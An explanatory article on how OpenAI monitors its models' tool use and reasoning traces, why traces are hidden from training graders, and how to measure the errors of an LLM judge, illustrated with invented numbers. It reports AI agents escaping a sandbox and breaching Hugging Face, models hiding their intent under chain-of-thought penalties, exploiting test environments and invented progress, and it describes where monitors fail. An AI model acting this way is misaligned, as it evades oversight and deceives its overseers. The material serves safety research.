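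Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) described how OpenAI monitors its most capable models when they use tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. This adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's later article, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reported that the system also had reviewer models that read the reasoning and tool use before the investigators took over.

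Several layers of monitoring make sense when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and a monitor catches that run but also flags 2% of harmless ones. Of the roughly 21 runs flagged per 1,000, about 20 are false alarms. Later layers can be used to check those 21 runs more closely.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the record of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the system would have caught that attack. But the replay used all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the trace contributed, and one incident can't show how often the system raises false alarms.

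### Why developers hide the trace from training graders

OpenAI shows a model's reasoning trace to its monitors but recommends hiding it from the graders that score the model during reinforcement learning. During this training, the model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, including the wording of their traces. One common method compares each score with the average for the same problem.

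Suppose a model attempts the apple problem twice and answers 150 both times, but one trace is tidy and the other contains a slip that the model corrects. A grader that sees only the answers gives both attempts a 1, so training favours neither. A grader that also sees the traces might give the tidy attempt 0.9 and the other 0.6. Training compares each score with the average, 0.75, so it makes the tidy trace more probable and the other less probable. Over many rounds, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well without getting better at solving problems.

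The same thing can happen with misbehaviour. If a model cheats in the same way in two attempts but admits it in only one trace, a grader that penalises the admission favours the other attempt. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* covers guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so they have to detect these from what the model does. But a grader that can't see the reasoning will sometimes reward a right answer that the model reached through bad reasoning, or cheating that leaves no sign in the output.

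OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought during a limited amount of training for some released models, as it disclosed in *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. It fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

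This result is compatible with the one from 2025. A grader that happens to see the trace while scoring something else probably puts less pressure on the trace than a deliberate penalty for bad thoughts does. The tests may also have missed small amounts of damage, so "no clear evidence" is a weak reason to relax the rule.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by contrast, deliberately trains the trace. The training encourages the trace to keep information about the model's upcoming output, rather than rewarding reasoning that looks well behaved. Monitors then predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. The risk from training on traces may therefore depend on what the training rewards, although three benchmarks are not enough to show that the method would be safe for the most capable models.

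### What each kind of input measures

| What the judge sees | What the score measures | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Whether the judge can confirm the answer itself | Rejects right answers that it can't confirm |
| Question, answer and reference | Whether the answer matches the reference | Repeats mistakes in the reference |
| Question, answer and trace | Whether the answer seems right in light of the argument | Accepts wrong answers with plausible reasoning |
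| The same, with an instruction to score only the reasoning | Whether the steps support the answer | May excuse gaps when the answer is right |
| Question and trace, without the source passages | Whether the reasoning seems sound and correct | Can't detect misquoted sources |
| An agent's actions and screenshots | Whether the record shows that the agent succeeded | Misses more real successes |
| Actions, screenshots and the agent's reasoning | Whether the record and the agent's account suggest success | Accepts invented progress |
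| Trace and actions, for monitoring | Whether there are signs of misbehaviour | Flags harmless reasoning and misses motives the trace omits |

### Scoring the same sample twice

An evaluator can find out which errors a particular judge makes by scoring one labelled sample with and without the trace:

1. Collect outputs from the system that the judge will score in practice, including enough wrong ones to estimate both error rates.
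2. Label them without using the judge or the trace, for example with a program, software tests or human experts. For an agent, check the final state of the website or database.
3. Fix the judge's model, prompt, settings and rating scale. Score every output without the trace, then score the same outputs with it. For an agent, show the actions and screenshots both times.
4. Repeat the pass without the trace to see how many verdicts change by chance.
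5. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate for each pass, the number of verdicts that switched in each direction, and exactly what the judge saw.

The following invented results are for 200 wrong and 200 right answers.

| | Without trace | With trace | Switched to accept | Switched to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 32 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) | 30 | 6 |

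Because both passes use the same outputs, the uncertainty depends on the verdicts that switched. If b switched one way and c the other among n outputs, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the wrong answers, the standard error is √(44 − 2) / 200, or 3.2 percentage points. The 10-point rise in false acceptances therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. The 12-point fall in false rejections has an interval of about 6 to 18 points.

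Balanced accuracy rises only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so reporting it alone would hide two large changes. Whether to show the trace depends on what share of answers are right in actual use. Across 1,000 answers, showing it would reduce the judge's errors from 210 to 134 if 80% of the answers are right, but increase them from 240 to 296 if only 20% are.

Whether to show the judge the trace also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two options are almost equal even when 80% of the answers are right, with weighted error totals of 410 without the trace and 414 with it.
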